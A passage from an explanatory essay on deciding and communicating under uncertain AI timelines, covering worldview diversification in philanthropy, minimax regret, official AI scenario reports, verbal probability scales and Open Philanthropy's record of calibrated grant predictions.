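This foundation is risk-neutral and spreads its money only because the last dollars in a large programme achieve less than the first dollars in a small one. With square-root returns, the best split has an expected value of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for putting everything on the early programme. An even split gives 0.71, so most of the gain comes from choosing the right proportions.

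The calculation also assumes that each programme would do the same amount of good if its worldview were right. If the late programme would do three times as much good as the other, its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and with square-root returns it should get 62% of the money.

The foundation should base its split on the whole field's funding, including other donors' contributions. If a total of $100 million should be split 84 to 16 between the early and late programmes, and other donors have already given the late one $20 million, the foundation should give everything to the early one. A small donor barely changes the total in either field, so its returns are close to linear and it should usually pick one.

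### Open Philanthropy's case for spreading money

The best-known argument for dividing a budget in this way is Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Karnofsky led the funder Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, when he wrote it. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, such as reducing catastrophic risks or improving the lives of farm animals. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

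Karnofsky began with the case against diversifying. A company that loses all its money goes bankrupt, but a philanthropist suffers no special penalty for a failed grant, so a funder might do the most good by betting everything on its best guess. Karnofsky accepted the aim of doing the most good but thought that returns diminish too quickly for this to be a good bet. He roughly estimated that, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year in a cause, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Cook and Corlouer's assumption about research implies that returns diminish at almost exactly the same rate.

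In his example, a funder chooses among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one, an equal division does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10. The ideal division gives the best worldview 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, and does 15.7 units. If the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it would beat an equal division. Karnofsky likewise said that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

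His second argument was option value. Open Philanthropy expected to change its mind over the following decade, and it could expand its work on a cause much faster if it already had staff and contacts there. He thought one full-time employee, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, provided most of the benefit. Keeping the option open therefore costs far less than running a full programme.

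Karnofsky's third argument was about fairness. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew how much money each would have. They might agree that anyone who became very rich would fund the others' causes too, up to the point where returns fall steeply. Under his estimate of returns, the rich person's favourite cause would lose at most about half of what it could have achieved, and the others would gain far more.

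### Disagreements about facts and about values

The fairness argument is weak when people disagree only about dates. A trustee who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2045 may want to prevent the same catastrophe, so they can put their probabilities into one calculation. Later evidence should also show whose forecast was closer.

People with different values may have no common scale for comparing outcomes. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that a dollar spent on campaigns against cages did the equivalent of giving hens 100 extra years of life, while saving one year of human life cost about $100. Someone who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life should consider the campaigns 10,000 times as effective as saving human lives at that cost, while someone who gives hens no moral weight should consider them worthless. More evidence about the campaigns would not resolve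 this disagreement.

In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy pointed out that averaging can give very different answers depending on the unit. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a human year is worth 100 hen years and that it is worth a million. If the funder measures value in human years, a hen year is worth about 0.5% of a human year on average. If it measures value in hen years, a human year is worth about 500,000 hen years on average, which makes a hen year worth only 0.0002% of a human year. The two answers differ by a factor of 2,500 even though the funder's credences are the same.

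The 2018 update therefore proposed dividing the money into "buckets" and judging each bucket's grants by a different worldview. It called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" and instead proposed adjusting each bucket's size for how plausible its worldview was and how much was at stake if that worldview was right. The current explanation, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, gives moral disagreement as its first reason for diversifying and diminishing returns as its second. It acknowledges that the funder "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and that the philosophical view behind this approach is controversial.

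Many worldviews mix facts and values. Sarma and colleagues want experts to make clear whether they disagree about facts, models or values. One way to identify the source of a disagreement is to ask each side what it would fund if it knew the date of AGI for certain. If the sides would then fund the same things, they can average their probabilities or pay for better evidence. If they wouldn't, a better timeline forecast won't resolve the dispute.

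People who disagree about a forecast can sometimes still agree on what to do. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) explains why Coefficient Giving was spending its global health money faster. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and a colleague had different AI timelines. But the organisation generally expected safe transformative AI to make the world much richer and reduce the need for such giving, so any substantial chance of it arriving soon was a reason to spend more now. This reason was secondary to the organisation's expectation that much more money would become available later.

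### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described the minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities. For each option and each possible future, the decision-maker works out the regret (Raiffa and Schlaifer's opportunity loss), which is how far the option falls short of the best one in that future. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

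The table applies the rule to the foundation's two programmes and its robust option. It also includes an implausible future in which AI research stalls for 50 years and the slow programme has a payoff of 20. All the payoffs are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Option | Short timelines | Long timelines | 50-year stall | Worst regret without the stall | Worst regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
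| Fast programme | 10 (0) | 3 (5) | 3 (17) | 5 | 17 |
| Slow programme | 2 (8) | 8 (0) | 20 (0) | 8 | 8 |
| Robust option | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 7 (13) | 3 | 13 |

Under minimax regret, the foundation should choose the robust option if it considers only short and long timelines, but the slow programme if it adds the stall, even if nobody gives the stall more than a 1% chance. Adding the stall barely changes expected value. Moving one percentage point of probability from long timelines to the stall raises the slow programme's expected payoff from 5.6 to 5.72, still well below 7. Someone who wants a particular answer from minimax regret can often get it by adding a scenario, so the foundation should settle its list of scenarios before it computes any regrets.

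The rule can also favour splitting when returns are linear. If the robust option and the stall are left out, the foundation could put 62% of its money into the fast programme and 38% into the slow one. Its regret would be about 3.1 under either timeline, compared with a worst case of at least 5 if it funded only one programme. A funder who maximised expected value would not split the money.

Planners working on problems such as water supply often use a less demanding test, known as robust decision methods. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of scenarios, look for the conditions under which it fails, and prefer plans that do acceptably in most scenarios. If the foundation considers any payoff of at least 5 acceptable, the robust option passes in all three futures, the slow programme in two and the fast programme in one. Adding the stall doesn't change this answer. But the foundation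 still has to choose the scenarios and decide what counts as acceptable.

### A regulator that doesn't know how safety research works

Few studies have applied these methods to AI policy with actual numbers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among research to make AI more capable, research to make it safer, and service to customers. A regulator must set the shares before it knows how safety research works. The regulator can reduce service to customers by only a limited amount and can delay any advance in capability by at most 12 months.

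Gan considered 13 possibilities for how safety research works, which differ, for example, in how productive it is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. The regulator chooses the fixed shares with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares for a regulator who knew how safety research worked. In ten of the 13 cases, the chosen shares come within 0.15 percentage points of that benchmark. In the other three, safety research also makes AI more capable, and the worst regret is 5.90 percentage points if customers can use all the computing power freed when capability research ends.

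Those three cases also imply that the regulator should investigate whether safety research advances capability. Learning this would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

The method is sound, but the numbers are illustrative. Gan, an economist and the preprint's only author, took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. A choice with small regret can still carry a large risk. In the baseline case, the best fixed shares leave a 58% chance of catastrophe.

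A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows how one pessimistic scenario can rule out every plan. In it, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay no advance by more than a year. Under Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, the company would need to spend at least 17.2 of its 30 months working only on safety to make the final system safe enough. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as that estimate. A regulator who can't rule out that it is half as productive can't guarantee both.

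### Keeping options open

Revising the plan works well if useful evidence will arrive in time. When the foundation could learn the true timeline within a year and switching programmes reduced the payoff by 1, starting with the slow programme had an expected payoff of 8.4, compared with 7 for the robust option.

Sarma and colleagues recommend naming in advance the observations that would make an organisation reconsider. Their examples include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. They also suggest basing each policy on the evidence relevant to it. For instance, governments can adjust workforce policy once they observe job losses, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do.

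Some preparations have to be made before there is evidence to show which forecast is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats a wide range of timelines as plausible and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place if AGI arrived before 2030. Research that would produce useful results only in the 2030s can continue alongside it.

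A decision-maker who waits for forecasters to agree may be waiting for evidence that will not come. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study expected to learn very little about extinction risk by 2030, so a government that postponed an irreversible choice until they agreed would probably have to make it while they still disagreed, with less time to carry it out.

### Objections to dividing the budget

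Fixed shares with rigid annual budgets can prevent trades that supporters of every worldview would accept. Suppose a funder gives AI safety and global health $10 million each this year and next. The safety staff think money does twice as much good this year as next, while the health staff think the year makes no difference. If the health programme lends the safety programme $8 million now and gets $10 million back next year, its total rises from $20 million to $22 million. The safety programme then has $18 million now and nothing next year. Counting the good done by $1 million next year as one unit, its staff value this at 36 units, compared with 30 without the loan.

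Open Philanthropy's answer was to base funding on deals between worldviews. For example, causes focused on the long-term future could get more money if the estimated risk of civilisational collapse rose above one level, and less if it fell below another. Each worldview would then have more money when money mattered most to its goals. The organisation had not decided how to identify fair deals in practice, and people would also have to agree on who estimates the risk.

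When two programmes measure cost-effectiveness on the same scale, a simpler remedy is to move money between them until the last dollar does equal good in both. By July 2026, GiveWell, which recommends evidence-backed health charities, was funding only programmes at least six times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while Coefficient Giving was lowering its own minimum to about 4.5 times the same benchmark. A dollar moved from Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants to GiveWell's would therefore do about a third more good. Coefficient Giving gave closing such gaps as its main reason for increasing GiveWell's share. Berger thought GiveWell's safer grants also added modest value through diversification, but his colleague thought the comparison of minimums already accounted for this.

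Another objection is that the list of worldviews is arbitrary. If a funder splits money equally between "early AI" and "late AI", dividing "early AI" into two versions raises its share from half to two-thirds. Weighting by credence helps but doesn't always solve the problem. Dividing a worldview with a credence of 0.7 into two with 0.35 each leaves their combined share at 70% if returns are logarithmic, but lowers it from 84% to 73% if returns follow a square root.

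The best way to make the division of worldviews less arbitrary is to separate them only when they would lead a funder to spend money differently. In 2018, Open Philanthropy treated two worldviews about the long-term future as one because they led to much the same grants, although they differed on the moral weight of animals. Some arbitrariness remains. The organisation was then choosing mainly among three worldviews, and it now lists four, including one for scientific and technological progress.

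Hedging can also leave a programme too small to work. Open Philanthropy estimated that in some policy causes a funder might need about $20 million a year to attract the best staff and grantees. A funder with $30 million a year that followed a 70/30 split would spend $21 million on one cause and $9 million on the other, and the $9 million might achieve very little. The formulas above don't account for this because they assume returns diminish from the first dollar.

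Karnofsky recommended worldview diversification only for large funders, not for someone giving $100,000 a year. A smaller funder can put its main budget into one cause and pay for a single specialist in another, if that is enough to keep the option open. Funders can also diversify as a group. Three funders with $30 million each could come close to a 70/30 split if two backed the early worldview and one backed the late one. All three programmes would be large enough to work.

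## Communicating uncertainty to policymakers and executives

Ministers and chief executives usually see an adviser's one- or two-sentence summary of a forecast rather than the full probability distribution, and what the summary omits can matter more than the date it gives. If an adviser writes only "experts expect AGI in 2050", for instance, readers get the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel but not its spread, the condition attached to it, or the fact that other forecasters expect AGI much sooner.

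A briefing may also fail to define the event it forecasts. In September 2025, about 80 people, including two members of Congress, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), one speaker described AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that could leave governments and armies in a permanent fog of war, and a third described a system that greatly speeds up AI research. A legislator who is told there is "a 50% chance of AGI by 2035" could picture any of these, and each calls for different preparations.

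Leaving out a forecast's assumptions can mislead a minister about her own choices. For example, the AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A minister who is considering a slowdown needs to know that the forecast doesn't account for one.

### Words and numbers

Advisers lose information when they replace a probability with a word. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. Colleagues who had agreed to the wording told him they had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Tetlock gave the same range for "a distinct possibility" when he spoke at Harvard Kennedy School in 2026. He said that prominent experts have little reason to be more explicit, because if they give numbers,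 "the best they can do is tie", and they lose status if they turn out to be wrong.

Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range appears beside the term. In an online experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the terms that US intelligence agencies use. Participants read statements containing these terms and gave the probabilities they thought the terms meant. On average, 32% of answers matched the official meaning when people saw only the term, and 66% did when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note helped much less, probably because few readers looked at them.

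David Budescu and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment in 24 countries with sentences from climate reports. Readers took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the scientists had intended, and putting a numerical range beside each term reduced the error. An adviser who writes "very unlikely" for a 3% risk may therefore lead a minister to think the risk is several times higher.

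There is only limited evidence that decision-makers distrust numerical probabilities or read too much into them, though some advisers avoid numbers for fear of this. In survey experiments by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2017), national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to back risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those who received words. But using numbers made them more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) measured trust directly in five experiments with 5,780 members of the public. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words.

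The source of a forecast may matter more to readers than its format. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting, describes an experiment in which people received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore the advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than other participants' forecasts. Explaining in a briefing who made a forecast, and how, may therefore make some readers more likely to accept it and others less likely.

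### Two official scales

US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) both assign numbers to terms for uncertainty, but the numbers differ. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires the agencies' analysts to use set terms, as fp21 notes.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
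| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An American analyst would call an event with a 60% probability "likely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "about as likely as not". On the US scale, each term's range starts where the previous one ends, so each probability has roughly one term. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader who sees "likely" can't rule out near-certainty.

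Both scales separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate. The US directive forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. The IPCC rates confidence by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This distinction would be useful for AI forecasts, because a forecaster may give the same 30% after months of testing or five minutes' thought.

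Even a standard term can be too broad for a decision. The foundation in the opening example should switch programmes when the probability that AI overtakes its research passes 60%. The US term "likely" covers probabilities on both sides of that threshold, so the foundation couldn't decide what to fund from a briefing that used only that word.

### Plateau, acceleration or anything between

The most prominent official assessment of AI mostly avoids probabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote for governments with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They conclude that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, and that there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. They illustrate the range with four scenarios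 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support |
| Progress slows | Useful assistance with computer tasks, with clear instructions and human review |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals |

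A minister can test a policy against each scenario. For example, a rule that a person must approve every important action an AI system takes would be workable if AI is still an assistant in 2030, but might be very costly if AI does month-long projects on its own. She could therefore write the rule so that a later government can change it easily. Bengio and colleagues recommend this kind of contingency planning.

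She can't use the range to decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. If preparing for acceleration would cost £1 billion and save £5 billion should it happen, she needs to know whether the probability of acceleration is above 20%, and the four scenarios don't come with probabilities. She might assume that they are equally likely, which would put acceleration at 25%, but nobody has claimed that they are.

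Disagreement among experts is a poor reason to leave out numbers, since an assessment can give each group's estimate separately. Bengio and colleagues do this once, citing a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues then write that "forecasters' estimates" increased to 18% in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. They must mean the superforecasters, because 18% would be a decrease for the experts, but a hurried reader could easily miss that.

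Summaries can also omit the year from which growth is measured. According to the chapter's opening box, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. The text later gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold if the recent trend continues. At fivefold growth a year, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so the two figures may start from different years. A briefing that copies only the box would give a figure about 25 times smaller than one that copies the text.

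### Official scenarios compared

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD paper that presents the four scenarios, deliberately gives no probabilities for them. The experts consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress, and the evidence up to October 2025 was too weak to rule out any scenario.

Four months later, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) set out five scenarios on three trajectories. It also treats likelihood as outside its scope, but its first key finding, that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", is a forecast and conflicts with the OECD's view that a plateau is plausible. In its slowest trajectory, progress slows but doesn't stop, so a department that tests its plans only against these scenarios won't find out how those plans would do if progress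 stopped.

The British scenarios also differ in more than capability. Two of them assume the same slowdown, but in one AI causes little disruption, while in the other people adopt it widely and security measures struggle to contain the harm. This difference is useful to a labour ministry, which needs to know how many firms will use AI as well as what it can do. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

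Readers should not treat the scenarios as equally likely, because of how they were selected. For the original set in 2023, the office took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, so an unlikely scenario could be chosen because it differed from the others. The 2026 set updates these five. Weighting the scenarios equally would give "take-off" a 20% chance, while weighting the trajectories equally would give it 33%.

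*AI Scenarios for Europe*, from the non-governmental German appliedAI Institute, gives probabilities for three scenarios: 5% for a plateau, 50% for continued progress and 45% for acceleration. It recommends 19 measures whatever happens and another 12 to prepare for the two faster scenarios. A minister who doubts the 45% can still work out whether a lower figure would change her decision.

The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty, calculating probabilities doesn't resolve anything, and that scenarios expose blind spots. I think this is a good argument for using scenarios alongside probabilities, but not instead of them. fp21 found strong evidence that trained forecasters and statistical models improve accuracy, but little evidence that scenario methods work, partly because their users have shown little interest in testing them.

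The other common response to uncertainty is to look for "no-regrets" actions, which help whatever the timeline. Many participants at the Capitol meeting preferred these to predicting exact dates. The options that the Federation of American Scientists drew from the discussion include better government testing of AI and a single office to coordinate the response to AI risk. These seem sensible under any forecast, but they require money and staff, and a government needs probabilities to decide how large to make them.

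### A story with a date

*AI 2027* took the opposite approach and told one detailed story with dates, which made the year easy to misread. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, shortly before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten gave one practical reason for keeping 2027: "it would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

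The most likely year can be much earlier than the median, and a story built from the most likely steps can end even earlier. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will tell a story that lasts three years. But the chance that all three stages go quickly is 0.6³, or about 22%. The most likely total is five years, with a probability of 43%, because any one of the three stages could be the slow one.

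AI 2027 gave its authors' later median in a footnote, but the title and the story both used 2027, and the accompanying research and simulations made the date look like the result of a calculation. Many readers took 2027 as the team's central forecast. Even close readers mistook the median for the mode, reporting that the authors had called the scenario faster than their modal forecast when they had called it faster than their median.

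In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the story. When Douthat asked whether the US might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would not pause too. The interview is good evidence that a vivid scenario can get a vice president's attention, but it isn't good evidence that the story changed a policy.

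In early 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had progressed about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. Yet by November 2026, the project's forecasters again thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. Someone who remembered only the year would have thought the team was right, then wrong, then right again, although its members had been shifting probability between nearby years throughout.

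### From forecasts to advice

In February 2026, the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, launched a competition to turn forecasts into advice that a minister could use. Its professional forecasters supplied five forecasts, with their reasoning, about events in the next 18 to 24 months. The topics were autonomous AI agents, jobs in UK finance and IT, a possible crash in AI markets, autonomous weapons and biological threats. Entrants chose one forecast, said where they disagreed with it, and wrote to the relevant Secretary of State with up to three options, the costs and risks of each, and a recommendation.

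The organiser was concerned that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, while most work on AI safety policy reads like a literature review. He divided government decisions into eight stages, from someone noticing an issue to officials carrying out the policy, and argued that most AI safety work stops at the first two. In his view, policy advice consists of two predictions, one about what will happen and one about how the proposed action would change it, and reports rarely state either explicitly.

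The competition drew 29 entries, written on a four-page template. Judges with experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy graded them. The entries the Swift Centre singled out included advice on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips, a British doctrine on autonomous weapons, and a plan to prevent deaths from outbreaks linked to AI models. The centre published all the entries and said it would help the best entrants reach decision-makers.

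The centre has not reported that any official adopted the advice. The results show that people outside government will write in this format, but not that officials make better decisions with it. To test that, the centre could randomly assign officials to receive either the four-page advice or a conventional report on the same forecast, then compare their decisions. It could also check whether each group remembers the forecast's probability and conditions.

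### One forecast, written twice

Here is an invented briefing of a kind that many ministers will recognise:

> Experts warn that AI could soon be capable of serious attacks on hospitals. This is a real possibility in the coming years, although opinions differ. Ministers may want to consider strengthening resilience.

The minister can't tell what would count as an attack, how probable it is or what she would be paying for. With the same evidence, her officials could have written:

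> You need to decide by 1 March 2027 whether to spend £30 million on backup systems for hospital networks. We recommend that you do. Six forecasters give an average probability of 35% that, by the end of 2028, an AI model on public sale will take over our replica of a hospital network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help. They assume that governments place no new limits on releasing models. Their estimates range from 15% to 55%. Three of them work in hospital security and three are generalists with good forecasting records. They relied mainly on our last four tests, in which the best model's score rose from zero to two out of ten. We don't know how well the replica predicts attacks on real hospitals. We expect the backups to prevent £150 million of damage if a model reaches this level, and almost none otherwise. They are therefore worth buying if the probability is above 20%,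 and five of the six forecasters think it is. We will test the latest models again in January. If the best still scores two or less, the forecasters expect to lower their average to about 15%, and we would advise against the purchase.

The second version takes about a minute longer to read, but it lets the minister disagree with one part while accepting the rest. If she thinks the backups would prevent only £75 million of damage, the threshold rises to 40%, so she should turn them down even if she accepts the 35% forecast.

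## Recording forecasts with grants and policies

Officials can check a forecast later if the briefing gives a probability, an event and a date, and if someone keeps the forecast and finds out what happened. Open Philanthropy began recording forecasts with its grants in early 2016. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to state the predictions already implicit in its decisions and to learn later how accurate they were.

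*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) lists further reasons to record forecasts, taken from an internal document by Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser. A numerical probability is clearer than "seems likely", and recording it preserves what the funder expected of a grantee, which is easy to forget. When nobody can measure how much good a grant did, the funder can at least check whether the events it predicted happened.

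### The prediction table

The investigator who recommends a grant writes an internal proposal with the case for the grant and any reservations. An optional section lists predictions in a table, with columns for the probability, the event, the date and a later score of "true", "false" or "not assessed". If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores the predictions then. Otherwise, staff ask for the scores once the predictions come due. A database shows investigators how often their predictions at each level of confidence came true.

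An early example is Open Philanthropy's August 2016 grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would also meet a second condition. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give much soon. Anyone with the centre's accounts could check its spending, but spending does not measure whether the centre made AI safer.

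The Brier score summarises a set of predictions in one number. If *p* is the stated probability of an event, and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then for *n* predictions

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a talk at a Global Priorities Institute workshop, Prieto (2022) gave three sample predictions about the institute. He could already score the third as true because he was there. The outcomes shown below for the other two are invented.

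| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute hires at least two postdocs | 80% | Happens | 0.04 |
| It publishes at least three papers on population ethics | 60% | Doesn't happen | 0.36 |
| It runs a workshop on forecasting existential risk | 40% | Happens | 0.36 |

The average is 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. One more paper would have met the institute's target and lowered the average to 0.187. Three predictions are therefore far too few to judge a forecaster.

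### The 2022 review

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false and 115 as "not assessed", for example because the wording was too vague or the grant never happened. The other 487 were overdue.

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
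| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

(Each band includes its upper limit, so a prediction of exactly 90% is in the 80–90% band.)

Prieto concluded that the organisation was reasonably well calibrated except above 90%. Only eight predictions were in that band, and three of them failed. If the eight were independent and each had a 95% chance of coming true, the probability of three or more failing would be less than 1%. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but eight predictions are too few to show how large the overconfidence was. Prieto's method gives a 90% credible interval of roughly 34% to 83% for the true success rate.

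When Open Philanthropy posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that the small errors in other bands also mostly reflected overconfidence. For instance, events given a probability below 20% happened more often than forecast. Prieto agreed and fitted a line to the ten bands. Its slope had a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to just under 1, where 1 would be perfect, so staff should probably have moved their estimates slightly towards 50%.

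The average Brier score was 0.217. The sensible baseline is 0.25, because 51% of the events happened and someone who knew only that could do no better than say about 50% each time. Prieto divided the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of the events).

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. It could have been as high as 0.25. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213, so a large improvement would have required knowing more about each grant. Muehlhauser thought resolution was low because investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer on them would be worthwhile.

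Training might help a little. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in geopolitical tournaments. The same gain would lower the 0.217 score to about 0.19–0.20, but many of the funder's staff had already done hours of calibration training. Prieto saw no sign that their accuracy was improving over time.

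He also found no clear relationship between a prediction's accuracy and its time horizon. This is weak support for long-range forecasts of AI, because about half the predictions covered two years or less and only 13% covered four years or more. Investigators also chose what to predict, and may have made long-range predictions only about events that seemed fairly predictable. In forecasting tournaments where organisers choose the questions, accuracy usually falls as the horizon lengthens.

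### Who writes and scores the predictions

The investigator who writes a prediction usually scores it too, because they are in contact with the grantee. Prieto warned that investigators might choose easy events to predict or score ambiguous ones in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. The scored predictions also aren't a random sample, because many predictions that were overdue for scoring belonged to active grants awaiting a renewal decision. If the 487 overdue predictions had an average Brier score of 0.30, the average for scored and overdue predictions together would be 0.25, no better than the baseline.

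A forum reader asked whether investigators might inflate the probability of success to sell a grant, which could explain the overconfidence above 90%. Prieto replied that he wasn't sure how predictions affected decisions and would defer to the decision-makers. His impression was that they treated predictions as one piece of evidence among others.

The data are some evidence that forecasters didn't widely inflate their probabilities. Only 2% of predictions were about something going wrong, so widespread inflation would have made the average stated probability much higher than the share of events that happened. The average was about 50%, taking the middle of each band, and at most 55%, while 51% of the events happened. But a few inflated predictions about grants that senior staff doubted would barely affect these averages.

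Another reader suggested that a colleague should read each proposal and choose the events to predict, so that investigators couldn't as easily pick easy or unimportant ones. Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar, but Prieto doubted it could do this for every grant, because the colleague would need a lot of confidential background and the investigators had little time to explain it.

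### Later reviews

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doesn't appear to have published another review of its grant predictions. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced that a forecasting team would manage the internal forecasting process and occasionally publish what it learned. Coefficient Giving ended its separate Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make predictions. Judging by their time horizons, at least 1,000 of the predictions that weren't yet due in March 2022 should have come due since. A new review could more than double the sample and might show whether accuracy has improved.

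Another funder, GiveWell, published a comparable review, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), which covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's researchers were also slightly overconfident. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they forecast, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. They also often expected work to get done sooner than it did.

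Some of GiveWell's forecasts were about its own future analysis. In January 2022, it funded chlorine dispensers for drinking water and gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, its best estimate of their cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level. By then, GiveWell hadn't updated the estimate, because it had too little new data. Researchers could instead have predicted what share of households an independent survey would find using the chlorine, and paid for the survey in advance.

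### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts are when they look ten or more years ahead, but reported that he could learn little from the historical record. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and most came without the probabilities needed to judge calibration. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if she claimed 90%. There was also usually no simple forecast of the same events for comparison, so nobody could tell whether a good record reflected skill or easy questions.

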